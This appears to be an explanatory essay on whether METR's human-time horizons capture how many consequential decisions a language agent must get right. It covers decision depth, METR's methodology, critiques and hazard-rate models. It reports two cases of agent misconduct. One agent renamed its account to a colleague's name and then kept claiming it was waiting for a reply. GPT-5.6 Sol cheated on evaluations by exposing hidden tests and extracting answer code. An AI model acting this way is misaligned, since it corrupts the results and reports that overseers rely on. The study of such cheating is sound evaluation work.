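# Does human working time measure how many decisions a language agent must get right?

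## What makes a task long for a person and for an agent

A language agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task by choosing an action, receiving the result and then choosing the next action. People use agents to write and repair software, search the web, fill in forms and analyse data. Researchers often compare agents by the length of the tasks they can finish. The best-known measure is the 50% time horizon from METR, a non-profit research institute. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which the agent has an even chance of success according to a fitted curve. METR (2026) estimated in January that time horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

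However, two programmers can spend an hour on very different work. One might type out variations on a program that already works, while the other thinks for most of the hour and then enters a single irreversible command. A language model can produce the variations in a minute or two, but the command is just as risky when the model enters it.

### The agent loop

A language model only reads and writes text, in tokens that are usually short words or pieces of longer ones. Software called a harness or scaffold turns the model into an agent. The model requests an operation, such as running a command, opening a file or searching the web, by writing a tool call in a fixed format. The harness carries out the operation, adds the result to the text the model reads next, and runs the model again. This loop ends when the model replies without a tool call or the run reaches a limit on steps, tokens or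 time.

One pass through the loop is an agent step, which many papers call a "turn". In the documentation for its agent software, Anthropic estimates that answering a question about which files a folder contains takes two or three turns. Restructuring a program's login code and updating the tests can take dozens of tool calls.

A step has no fixed size. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that type commands into a terminal. In its harness, one reply may hold a whole script with loops and branches, which then runs to the end without the model. An agent that works through a graphical screen may use a whole step for one mouse click. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of the field, also reports as a recurring finding that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. A step count therefore depends on the model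 and the harness as well as the task.

Action granularity is the amount of work that one step covers. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn to act from rewards, has had a precise way to describe it since the 1990s. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) treated a stretch of behaviour as a single choice, called an option. An option specifies the situations in which it may start, a rule for picking elementary actions while it runs, and a condition for stopping. For example, their option for opening a door can start only where there is a door, covers reaching, grasping and turning the knob, and stops once the door is open. If an option begins at moment t and runs for k elementary steps, the agent chooses again only at moment t + k. An elementary action is an option with k = 1. If each choice covers k elementary steps on average,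 a task of T steps needs about T/k choices, so an agent that writes scripts of five hundred small edits each needs twelve choices to make six thousand edits. The stretches can vary in length. *PACE* (2026) describes a system that picks, at each decision, how many moves to make before it looks again. It solved one puzzle in four decisions by making the safe moves in long stretches.

### Four counts of length

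T/k is a number of choices, and most of them may not matter. That leaves four things to count in a task:

- Human time is the working time that a skilled person needs for it, measured or estimated.
- Agent steps are the passes through the loop that an agent makes.
- Consequential decisions are choices after which the chance of success differs markedly between the available options. The name of a variable is rarely one. Which of two databases to treat as the live one usually is.
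- Irreversible actions are actions whose effect nobody can undo at acceptable cost, such as deleting the only copy of some data.

An agent can make a mistake at any step, and in any line within a step. But if the next test exposes the mistake, the agent may lose only a step or two.

An agent can take many actions in a single run but make few changes to the world outside it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was, then copy the code and start a server. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run took 98 actions and 22 minutes, but Wang and colleagues find only two changes to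 the outside world, the renamed account and the misdirected message, and hold that these are what matter. Neither change was a disaster, since an administrator could have restored the name. But resetting the agent to an earlier point would have left the account renamed, so reversibility depends on the world outside the agent, not on how well the harness saves the agent's state.

We also learn little about the task from the 98 actions, because a directory search and one correctly addressed message might have unblocked it. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) makes the general point that a task is not long just because an agent takes fifty actions while repeatedly failing at something simple.

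### Decision depth

"Decision depth" has no settled definition, and papers use similar terms for different quantities. *The Horizon Gap* classifies a task as long-horizon by how many sequential decisions or actions it requires, which treats two of the four counts as one. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* distinguishes the fewest effective actions a perfect agent would need to finish a task from the largest number of decision points on any path through it.

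Huang and colleagues come nearest to something one can measure. They borrow a pair of terms from parallel computing. Work is the number of operations a task needs when everything about the environment is known, and they estimate it by the lines of a reference solution. Depth is the number of turns that must happen in sequence, because the agent has to read one output before it can choose the next commands. In symbols,

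D* = min over π of max over e of n(π, e),

where π is a strategy, e is a possible starting state of the computer, and n(π, e) is the number of turns the strategy needs to pass from that state. The states in question all fit the instruction and look alike to the agent before it acts; they differ in details such as software versions and default settings. D* is thus the fewest turns that suffice whichever state the agent turns out to face. A script that branches on the results of its own commands adds no depth, provided that the model could list the possible results in advance. An error message that it could not have foreseen adds a turn.

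Huang and colleagues told agents that they had at most 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 turns, stopped them at the cap, and estimated a task's depth as the smallest cap at which either of two models passed. Of 296 solved tasks from four machine-generated datasets, 94% passed within three turns. TMax's creators report an average of 16.3 turns for their dataset, but its median depth was one, meaning that for at least half of its solved tasks a model could write every command at once without reading any output. Tasks that no model passes get no estimate, and in two of the four datasets the main test model solved fewer than a third of the sampled tasks, so the deepest ones may well be missing. On 105 solved tasks that people had written or reviewed, deeper tasks had lower pass rates among other models even after a correction for work (a rank correlation of −0.31), whereas the ordinary turn count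 showed no relation to pass rates after controlling for depth.

This is still not quite a count of decisions. Waiting a turn for a slow program adds to depth, as does reading a long file in three parts, even when neither affects the outcome. One turn can also contain several choices that settle the outcome. Decision depth will mean the number of consequential decisions that an agent must get right one after another, each depending on earlier ones. This definition is harder to apply, because judging whether a choice was consequential requires knowing how the run would have gone had the agent chosen otherwise.

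### Forty parsers and a live database

Two invented tasks show how the counts can disagree. Suppose first that a company keeps records from forty kinds of machine, in similar file formats that each have a written description. The company wants a parser for each format, which is a program that reads a file and turns it into a table. A programmer needs about twelve minutes per parser to read the description, adapt the previous parser and try it on a sample, so all forty take about eight hours.

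An agent reads the forty descriptions in one step and looks at sample files in the next. In the third step it writes a shared reader with forty short format definitions, and in the fourth it runs the samples. It spends seven more steps repairing definitions that failed, then runs everything again in the twelfth. The only choice that matters much is whether to build the shared reader or write forty separate programs. A test on a few samples exercises most of the code if the reader is shared, but an error in a separate program stays hidden until someone tests that program. Even if the agent writes separate programs, the original files stay intact and it can start over.

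The database job takes a person twenty minutes. An online shop stores each customer's address in two columns, an old one and a new one left over from a half-finished change. Someone has to merge them and delete the old one while customers keep placing orders, and the last backup is a day old.

The agent must first decide which column to trust where the two differ. The answer depends on which one the shop's website still updates. If it is the old one, the agent must then decide whether to stop new orders during the merge, because any address that arrives after the copying will be lost when the old column is deleted. Finally, it must decide what check is enough before the deletion. A row count is not enough, since it would be correct even if every row held the wrong address. Comparing a sample with the labels on recent parcels would show whether the agent had trusted the wrong column. If it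 had, deleting the old column would destroy the only copy of the current addresses.

An agent could do this in eight steps: inspect the tables, search the website's code, pause orders, merge, check, delete, resume orders, and confirm. It could also put most of these in one script and finish in two or three steps. It would still have to make the three decisions, but without seeing any results in between.

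| | Forty parsers | Live database |
|---|---|---|
| Human time | 8 hours | 20 minutes |
| Agent steps | 12 | 8 |
| Consequential decisions | 1 | 3 |
| Decision depth | 1 | 3 |
| Irreversible actions | 0 | 1 |

If an agent gets each consequential decision right 90% of the time, independently of the others, and repairs every lesser mistake, it will finish the parsers, which require one such decision, in 90% of attempts. It will finish the database, which requires three, in only about 73% (0.9³), even though the parsers take a person 24 times as long. These numbers are invented to make human time and the number of decisions rank the two tasks differently. How often real tasks follow this pattern is an empirical question.

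Defenders of human hours can give a good reply to the parser case, which is that the people whom researchers time also have computers. METR generally gives them the same instructions and affordances as the agents and asks them to work as quickly as possible. A skilled programmer who faces forty similar formats will also think of writing a shared reader, and may need three hours instead of eight. Work that a loop or a library can do takes a person almost no time, so the measured hours already leave out much of the mechanical work. METR also doesn't count a set of unrelated problems as one long task. It treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and by the same reasoning forty unrelated parsers would be a twelve-minute task done forty times.

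The reply removes only part of the gap, because even with good tools a person reads forty descriptions at reading speed, types, and looks up how a library works. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions, often writing code in one go and looking up fewer things. If that saving were the same on every task, hours would rank tasks as well as before. Any distortion comes from differences in the saving, which is large for the parsers and small for the database.

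### What a length measure is for

How much an unequal saving matters depends on what the measure of task length is for. People want such a measure to compare agents' capabilities, to predict how reliably an agent will do a given job, or to judge an agent's autonomy, meaning how far it can work without a person directing, correcting or approving its work.

A measure used to compare capability should not change with the agent. Human working time does not depend on any agent's habits, whereas the number of steps an agent takes does. On the tasks that Huang and colleagues built themselves, successful runs took about 34 turns with GPT-6.1 Sol and 62 with MiMo-V2.6-Flash, in part because the two models passed different tasks. A comparison over years also does not need much precision. In a January note, one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors concedes that the estimate for any single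 model is rough but defends the trend, which spans several orders of magnitude (METR, 2026).

Human working time alone is not enough to predict whether an agent will succeed at a task. METR tested an agent built on GPT-5, whose time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. These tasks take people roughly the same time, so something else explains the difference. Possible explanations include decision depth and the agent's familiarity with the kind of problem, but we can't distinguish between them from these results alone.

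Human hours mislead most easily about autonomy. According to the January note, a time horizon is not the time for which an AI system can work independently, and a horizon of some number of hours does not mean people can delegate every shorter task. Some jobs are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. The tasks behind the measure also offer few chances to do serious, permanent damage. *Against the METR graph*, Witkin's critique of the measure, quotes METR's admission that very few of them are "punishing". The manager of the invented company could let an agent write parsers overnight and look at the tables in the morning. She would want it to stop and ask before it deleted the address column, even though the whole job takes a person only twenty minutes.

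## METR's task suite: how human time became the measure

AI models soon reach high scores on most new tests, and a score on one test does not convert into a score on the next. Researchers who want to compare models over many years therefore need a scale that outlasts any single test. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring each task by how long it takes a skilled person.

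### Timing people

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks. METR developed 66 for the study, each a single step in a programmer's work that takes one to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take people from a minute to 30 hours. In one 56-minute task, a person works out rules from examples and uses them to convert data files from one format to another. The last seven came from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour machine-learning research problems. In January 2026 METR replaced this suite with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists them as 157 from HCAST, five from RE-Bench and the 66 single steps.

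For the longer tasks, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and recorded their screens. On HCAST, it paid bonuses for success and for beating other people's times. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If one person needs 30 minutes and another needs 120, the geometric mean is √(30 × 120) = 60 minutes, whereas the ordinary average is 75. People's times on the same task often differ several-fold, so a single slow worker would raise an ordinary average a lot. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicts agents' success better than the ordinary average does.

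A task's human time is based only on successful attempts, which made up 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench. Kwa and colleagues left out the failures because people often failed for reasons that don't apply to a model. Some got bored or lacked the right expertise, and the pay scheme made it worthwhile to guess or to give up early and move on to an easier task. But when someone gives up after six hours, the task would have taken them longer than that, and excluding the attempt loses this information. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that their times for the longest tasks are too short.

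METR rates the RE-Bench problems differently, at eight hours each, because that is how long people had to work on them. An agent succeeds if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at Berkeley, report in their reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, that METR has no usable timing for 29% of its 228 tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead. The share is much higher among long tasks. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that it rates at eight hours or more. For these long tasks, which matter most for the newest models, "human time" is therefore mostly an estimate of how long a person would need.

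### From success rates to hours

An agent then attempts each task several times, about eight in the 2025 paper and six under METR's current procedure. Each run counts as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve to the results of each agent, which one can write as

log-odds of success = a − b·log2(t),

where t is the task's human time in minutes. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. They are zero when p is 50% and positive when success is more likely than failure. The number b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and a is the log-odds on a one-minute task. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from ten minutes to twenty costs the agent as much as going from ten hours to twenty. METR also gives less weight to each task that has many near-copies, so that a dozen crossword puzzles don't dominate the fit.

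At the 50% horizon the log-odds are zero, so log2(t) = a/b and t = 2^(a/b). An agent with a = 4.2 and b = 0.6 therefore has a 50% horizon of 2^7, or 128 minutes. At 80% the odds are four to one and the log-odds are about 1.39, so log2(t) = (4.2 − 1.39)/0.6 ≈ 4.69 and the horizon is about 26 minutes. This gap is typical of the models in the 2025 paper, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

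This formula uses only one fact about a task, its human time t. It gives the same agent a 24% chance of success on any eight-hour task and an 83% chance on any twenty-minute task. The forty parsers took a human eight hours and the live database took twenty minutes, but an agent that got each consequential decision right 90% of the time would have had a 90% chance of success on the parsers and a 73% chance on the database. The two sets of predictions are compatible because METR's curve describes the average task of a given length in its suite, and it can be badly wrong about a task that is unusually easy or hard for its length.

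The curve has only two adjustable numbers, which also ties the 80% horizon to the 50% one. Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's January 2026 note on the limits of the measure, explains that an agent can improve on very long tasks and end up with a lower 80% horizon. If the improvement flattens the curve to a = 3.7 and b = 0.5, the 50% horizon rises from 128 to 169 minutes, but the 80% horizon falls from 26 to 25. Moss (2026) goes further, arguing in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude.

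### The horizons so far

The 2025 paper put GPT-2, released in 2019, at two seconds and o3, from April 2025, at about 110 minutes. METR's later table for the same suite lists o3 at 94 minutes. The figures below are 50% horizons with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min (28–94) | 60 min (32–106) |
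| o3 | 94 min (48–165) | 121 min (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 min (68–281) | 214 min (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min (110–1,268) | 320 min (170–729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | about 12 hours (5–66 hours) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | – | at least 16 hours |

GPT-5's horizon grew by 55% between the two columns although the model was the same. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance variation between runs. The new suite also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 in the right-hand column date from January. In March, METR (2026) corrected a fitting mistake, lowering recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

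The intervals widen towards the bottom of the table because the suite is running out of tasks that the best models fail. METR can estimate an agent's horizon precisely only if the agent solves some tasks and fails somewhat longer ones. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so little was left to set an upper limit on its horizon. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. METR's next capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), again reported in November that capabilities were getting harder to measure.

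METR interprets even the longest of these horizons as measuring how hard a task the agent can do, not how long it can work alone.

### How well human time predicts difficulty

Agents fail more often on tasks that take people longer, as we would expect if human time reflects difficulty. Kwa and colleagues compared the average success rate of all their models on each task with the logarithm of human time, which accounted for roughly four fifths of the variation (an R² of 0.83 in their chart and about 0.80 in their text).

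Part of that figure comes from the suite's range of task lengths, from one second to 30 hours. Every version of GPT-4 passed at least 97% of the single-step tasks, and most models scored close to zero on the eight-hour research problems. Almost any sensible measure of length would separate those two groups of tasks. Separating tasks that are closer together would be a harder test of human time as a measure.

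Kwa and colleagues give one reason to doubt that human time captures everything that makes a task hard. They calculated how much better or worse each model did on each task than its human time predicted, and compared these differences between models. The correlation was 0.38, against 0.71 for the raw success rates. If human time fully accounted for difficulty, the differences would be noise and the correlation would be near zero. Some tasks are evidently harder or easier for models than human time predicts, for reasons that the models share.

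Nguyen and Fithian looked at these reasons in a more systematic way. They gave every task its own difficulty score θ and every AI its own ability score α, and estimated both from the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks. In their model,

log-odds of success = α − βθ, with θ = f(log2 t) + the task's deviation from f.

This is item-response theory, a method that exam designers use to separate the difficulty of a question from the ability of a student. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. In METR's formula, f is a straight line, while Nguyen and Fithian allowed any smooth curve that never falls. They checked the predictions on task families left out of the fit. Their curve had a better average score than a straight line on all 12 of their accuracy measures.

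The curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for an AI. An agent whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold jump. The correction mainly affects GPT-4-era models. For the strongest models, the straight line and the curve give nearly the same estimates.

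Reading time may explain some of the flat stretch. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Long instructions add minutes for a person but almost nothing for a language model. This explanation is a guess that Nguyen and Fithian did not test.

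Individual tasks also scatter widely around the curve. Nguyen and Fithian judge human time to be a good predictor of difficulty over the whole suite, but a weak one for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes. They also looked at how often an AI's repeated runs on one task all succeeded or all failed. This happened for 83% of the pairs of AI and task, compared with the roughly 60% expected if human time fixed the chance of success and everything else were luck. Across the suite, then, an agent usually either can do a particular task or can't, as METR saw in GPT-5's results on tasks of about two hours.

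None of this overturns METR's main trend. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and their ability scores, which don't rely on a straight line, match METR's horizons almost perfectly once rescaled (R² = 0.996). METR's chart ranks the models well and shows steady improvement, but it is less good at converting that improvement into hours.

A small experiment by Kwa and colleagues shows how converting human time into an agent's chance of success can fail on a single task. The task was to find a fact in a folder of research papers, and the instructions said it was in "the AR report". In a second version, they scrambled the file and folder names and no longer said which document held the answer. People's time rose from 24 minutes to 53, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 model also rose, from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report",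 found nothing because the file had "ARA report" in its name, and then guessed. Without the name, it searched more broadly. The changes gave people more to read but removed the agent's worst choice. Kwa and colleagues stress that this is only one task, but the agent succeeded more often on the version that took people longer, the reverse of what the conversion predicts.

A larger counterexample comes from OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of more than 1,400 freelance programming jobs from Upwork that paid over $1 million in total. In his January note, Kwa reports that pay had no correlation with models' success on these jobs, and he says he still doesn't know why. One would expect a correlation if better-paid jobs take longer and longer jobs are harder for models. But pay is an imperfect stand-in for hours, since a client may pay more for urgent work or for a job few people want. Without timings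 for the same jobs, nobody can tell whether the correlation is missing because pay doesn't track time or because time doesn't track difficulty.

Critics have also objected to the principle of measuring tasks by human time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), which explains METR's results by a constant chance of failure per minute of human time, points out that some tasks are quick for people but hard for AI, such as simple spatial reasoning, while others are quick for AI but would take people extremely long. METR accepts this. Kwa says that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude, with those for visual computer use 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and that the measure doesn't suit every set of tasks. He makes the narrower claim that it works well enough within software and research tasks to show the rate of progress.

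### Whose hours?

Human time also depends on who does the task. Kwa and colleagues compared how long the code's maintainers and outside contractors took to solve a handful of real problems from METR's own code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes.

The agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. METR therefore advises people to think of a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project. That seems a fair convention, but the agents and the contractors struggled for different reasons, so a contractor's time can predict that the agents will fail without explaining why. Contractors often had to look up unfamiliar tools, while the models knew the tools but got lost in the wider codebase. The simplest problem for the maintainers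 was adding comments to ten files, which they finished in under five minutes. It took a contractor 93 minutes, and the models never fully succeeded in about 30 attempts.

Estimated times bring further errors. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software problems from open-source projects, and annotators estimated how long each would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Four problems estimated at under 15 minutes took Kwa and colleagues' contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, while two estimated at one to four hours took between two and three hours, as estimated. Some of the gap on the short problems must come from the contractors' unfamiliarity with the code, but an error that is large for short tasks and small for long ones distorts the trend as well as the individual horizons. On SWE-bench Verified the horizon doubled about every 70 days, half the 143 days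 that Kwa and colleagues found for 2024 models on their own suite.

Random errors matter much less. When Kwa and colleagues multiplied every human time by a random factor, the date at which they projected month-long horizons hardly moved. Kwa adds in his January note that METR's tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even an error that grows with length should have little effect on the long-run doubling time. However, he also reports his colleague Tom Cunningham's worry that most of the long tasks have no timings, and that if METR has consistently misjudged their lengths, it may also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. This worry seems worth taking seriously, because recent models' horizons differ by a factor of only ten or so, and the same error matters much more over that range than over a factor of 10,000.

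Some critics think METR's standard is too strict. By METR's own method, the people it timed have a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half, even though METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes instead to measure the task length up to which a model is more reliable than these people. By that measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizons over the same period. Kwa and colleagues think the human figure is artificially low because people had an incentive to give up early. If they are right, comparing models with these people makes the models look better than they are.

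### Few tasks, and tidy ones

The most common complaint about the suite is that it has too few tasks. Kwa explained in a comment on abstractapplic (2025), *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, that good tasks are very expensive, so METR made about as few as it could while keeping acceptable error bars, and still spent more than $150,000. By January he conceded that the shortage of tasks above two hours was becoming a problem. METR's new suite raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, but the suite soon had too few long tasks to measure better models as precisely. The remaining uncertainty carries over to forecasts. Moss fitted four plausible growth curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data, and they fitted about equally well but gave very different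 forecasts.

Witkin mainly objects that the tasks are unrealistic. They are self-contained, a program marks the answer, nobody else is involved, and the environment rarely changes while the agent works. Kwa and colleagues list these differences themselves and tried to measure how they affect agents' success. They checked each HCAST and RE-Bench task for 16 "messiness" factors, such as a limited resource, a changing environment or no provided way to check the answer. The average task had 3.2 of them and none had more than eight, whereas writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. On HCAST tasks, each extra factor lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points compared with what human time predicted. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that human time left unexplained.

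METR replies that messiness lowers agents' success rates but doesn't slow their improvement. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half of the suite. This is good evidence for mildly messy tasks, but it doesn't settle whether progress is as fast on work messier than anything in the suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's internal data that horizons on real research work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

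Two of the 16 factors come close to counting irreversible actions. For one, raters judged whether the agent would find it difficult to return the task to its starting state. For the other, they judged whether a fairly weak professional would have more than a 20% chance of making a mistake in the first half of the work that permanently lowered the best achievable score. But Kwa and colleagues added all 16 factors together, so we can't tell from their result how much harm irreversible mistakes do on their own.

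METR's suite would not be a good test of whether human working time measures how many decisions an agent must get right, because a single mistake can ruin an attempt at very few of its tasks. Kwa and colleagues say they kept it that way partly to save money on human timings. If one slip could ruin an eight-hour attempt, METR would have to pay for many more attempts to get a successful one. The main exception is submitting an answer too early.

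Kwa and colleagues list the ability to adapt to mistakes among the main causes of longer horizons. They read 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model and found that in 12 the agent had kept repeating an action that didn't work. Only two of 32 failures by o1 were of this kind. An agent that recovers well will do much better on a long task in which every error can be repaired, but this skill is of no use after an irreversible error such as deleting the only copy of a customer's address.

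### When the agent cheats

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than with any other public model run in the same harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the agent exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task GPT-5.6 Sol revealed the hidden tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

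If METR counts these runs as failures, as it usually does, the 50% horizon is about 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it excludes them, the horizon is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. If it counts them as successes, the horizon exceeds 270 hours.

The same runs can give such different answers because the horizon is 2^(a/b), so when the curve is already fairly flat, a small change in the slope b has a huge effect. For example, using invented slopes and keeping a at 4.2, a slope of 0.45 gives a horizon of about 11 hours, 0.35 gives 68 hours, and 0.30 gives 273 hours. A few runs on the longest tasks can flatten the curve this much, because the suite has so few tasks of that length to constrain the curve. Discarding the runs doesn't help much either, since it left METR with no data on several of the informative long tasks.

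The scoring rule also affects what human time refers to. METR timed people who solved the task as intended. An agent that finds the expected answer in a hidden file has done a different and possibly much shorter task, so it would be a mistake to credit it with the full human time. Counting the run as a failure is safer, but the agent might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

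## Why success falls with task length: rival explanations of the same data

However METR scores the runs in which an agent cheats, its curve shows only how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, not why. Several quite different explanations fit the results about equally well, and they imply different numbers of decisions in a two-hour task. The obvious explanation is that longer tasks contain more decisions, so the agent has more chances to get one wrong. If that were the only cause, we could hope to estimate the number of decisions from the curve.

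### A constant chance of failure

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord of the University of Oxford borrowed the simplest model from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next unit of time, given no failure so far. Ord supposed that an agent's hazard rate per minute of human work stays the same throughout a task. The agent's chance of success on a task with human time t is then

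S(t) = e^(−λt) = 2^(−t/h),

where λ is the hazard rate and h = ln 2/λ is the 50% horizon. Radioactive atoms decay by the same formula, so h is the agent's half-life.

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of finishing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both.

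The formula also implies that an agent is highly reliable only on tasks much shorter than its horizon h. It succeeds at least 80% of the time only on tasks up to 0.32 times h, because 2^(−0.32) ≈ 0.8. For 99% the limit is about h/70, and for 99.9% about h/700. An agent with a two-hour horizon would reach 80% on tasks of 39 minutes, 99% on tasks of less than two minutes, and 99.9% on tasks of about ten seconds.

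Ord drew these curves over METR's results for six agents and judged by eye that they fitted roughly as well as METR's own curves, which have two adjustable numbers instead of one. He called for a proper statistical test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 0.25 times its 50% horizon, against the predicted 0.32, and Ord put the difference within the margin of error. That is reasonable for one model, but in the 2025 paper the 50% horizon was generally four to six times the 80% horizon. A constant hazard implies a ratio of only about three, so it tends to underestimate the gap.

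Ord explains the constant hazard by proposing that a task consists of many subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the task. If a task has n subtasks and the agent succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of completing the task is pⁿ. If n grows in proportion to the time a human needs, the chance of success falls exponentially with that time. Ord also takes the fit as a sign that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

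### Sixty-nine decisions or seven

Suppose an agent has a two-hour horizon. If a two-hour task contains 69 consequential decisions and the agent gets each right 99% of the time, its chance of success is 0.99⁶⁹, or 50%. Its chance is also 50% (0.906⁷) if the task contains only seven such decisions and the agent gets each right 90.6% of the time.

Testing the agent on tasks of other lengths would not help. A four-hour task would contain 138 decisions in the first case and 14 in the second, and the agent would finish 25% of such tasks either way. The two curves coincide at every length. With d decisions per hour of human work, the hazard rate per hour is

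λ = −d · ln p,

and the success rates reveal only this product. They can't separate d from p.

Ord presents the same property as a strength. His formula gives the same answer whether one treats an hour's work as a single subtask, six ten-minute subtasks, or a 20-minute subtask followed by forty one-minute subtasks. This let him fit the curve without counting subtasks, but it also means nobody can infer the number of subtasks from the curve.

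The later version of *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* points out that, whatever the shape of the curve, the horizon doubles at every success rate if and only if the hazard rate halves at every point. In METR's 2025 results the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213, so Ord suggests that the hazard rate has been halving about every seven months. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR reads both horizons off the same curve. If the hazard rate did halve, the agent may have found a way of working that needs half as many decisions, such as writing one shared file reader instead of forty. It may instead have made the same decisions with half as many errors, or made just as many errors and repaired more of them.

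A reliability of 99% can mean two things. An agent might slip on one in a hundred decisions of every kind. Or there might be a hundred kinds of decision, and the agent always gets 99 of them right and one wrong. If longer tasks draw more decisions from the same pool, average success falls along the same curve in both cases, but trying again helps only with slips. Suppose the agent has three attempts at each task of length h and a reliable way to recognise a correct result. It will solve 87.5% of the tasks if its failures are slips, but still 50% if they come from decisions it always gets wrong.

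Random slips probably don't cause most failures, since Nguyen and Fithian found that an AI's repeated runs on the same task usually all succeed or all fail. The curve of success against task length is not enough to show this, because it would look the same if random slips did cause most failures.

### What repair does to the sums

The formula pⁿ counts every error as fatal, but agents can often notice a failed test and fix the cause. Let ε be the chance of an error at each step and r the share of errors that the agent repairs before they do lasting harm. An unrepaired error then has probability ε(1 − r) at each step, and the chance of finishing n steps is

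S = (1 − ε(1 − r))ⁿ.

An agent that makes errors on 2% of steps and repairs none of them completes a 200-step task 0.98²⁰⁰ = 1.8% of the time. If it repairs 95% of its errors, the chance of an unrepaired error falls to 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 per step, and it succeeds 0.999²⁰⁰ = 82% of the time. Its 50% horizon grows about twentyfold, from 34 steps to 693, even though it makes errors at the same rate.

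This undercuts Ord's inference that a constant hazard indicates poor recovery. An agent that repairs 95% of its errors at every stage also has a constant hazard, though a lower one. Evidence about repair has to come from the runs. The failed runs that Kwa and colleagues read suggest that some of the growth in horizons came from better repair.

The formula makes repair look easier than it is because it treats every error as equally repairable, when the errors that remain are likely to be those the agent finds hardest to notice. METR similarly argues that even if a model with twice the horizon needs half as many interventions from its supervisors, it will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each intervention will take more work.

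Few of METR's tasks penalize irreversible mistakes, so an agent could also lengthen its horizon twentyfold only by getting better at fixing its mistakes, and still be as likely to delete the wrong column in the hypothetical database job.

### When only the hardest subtask counts

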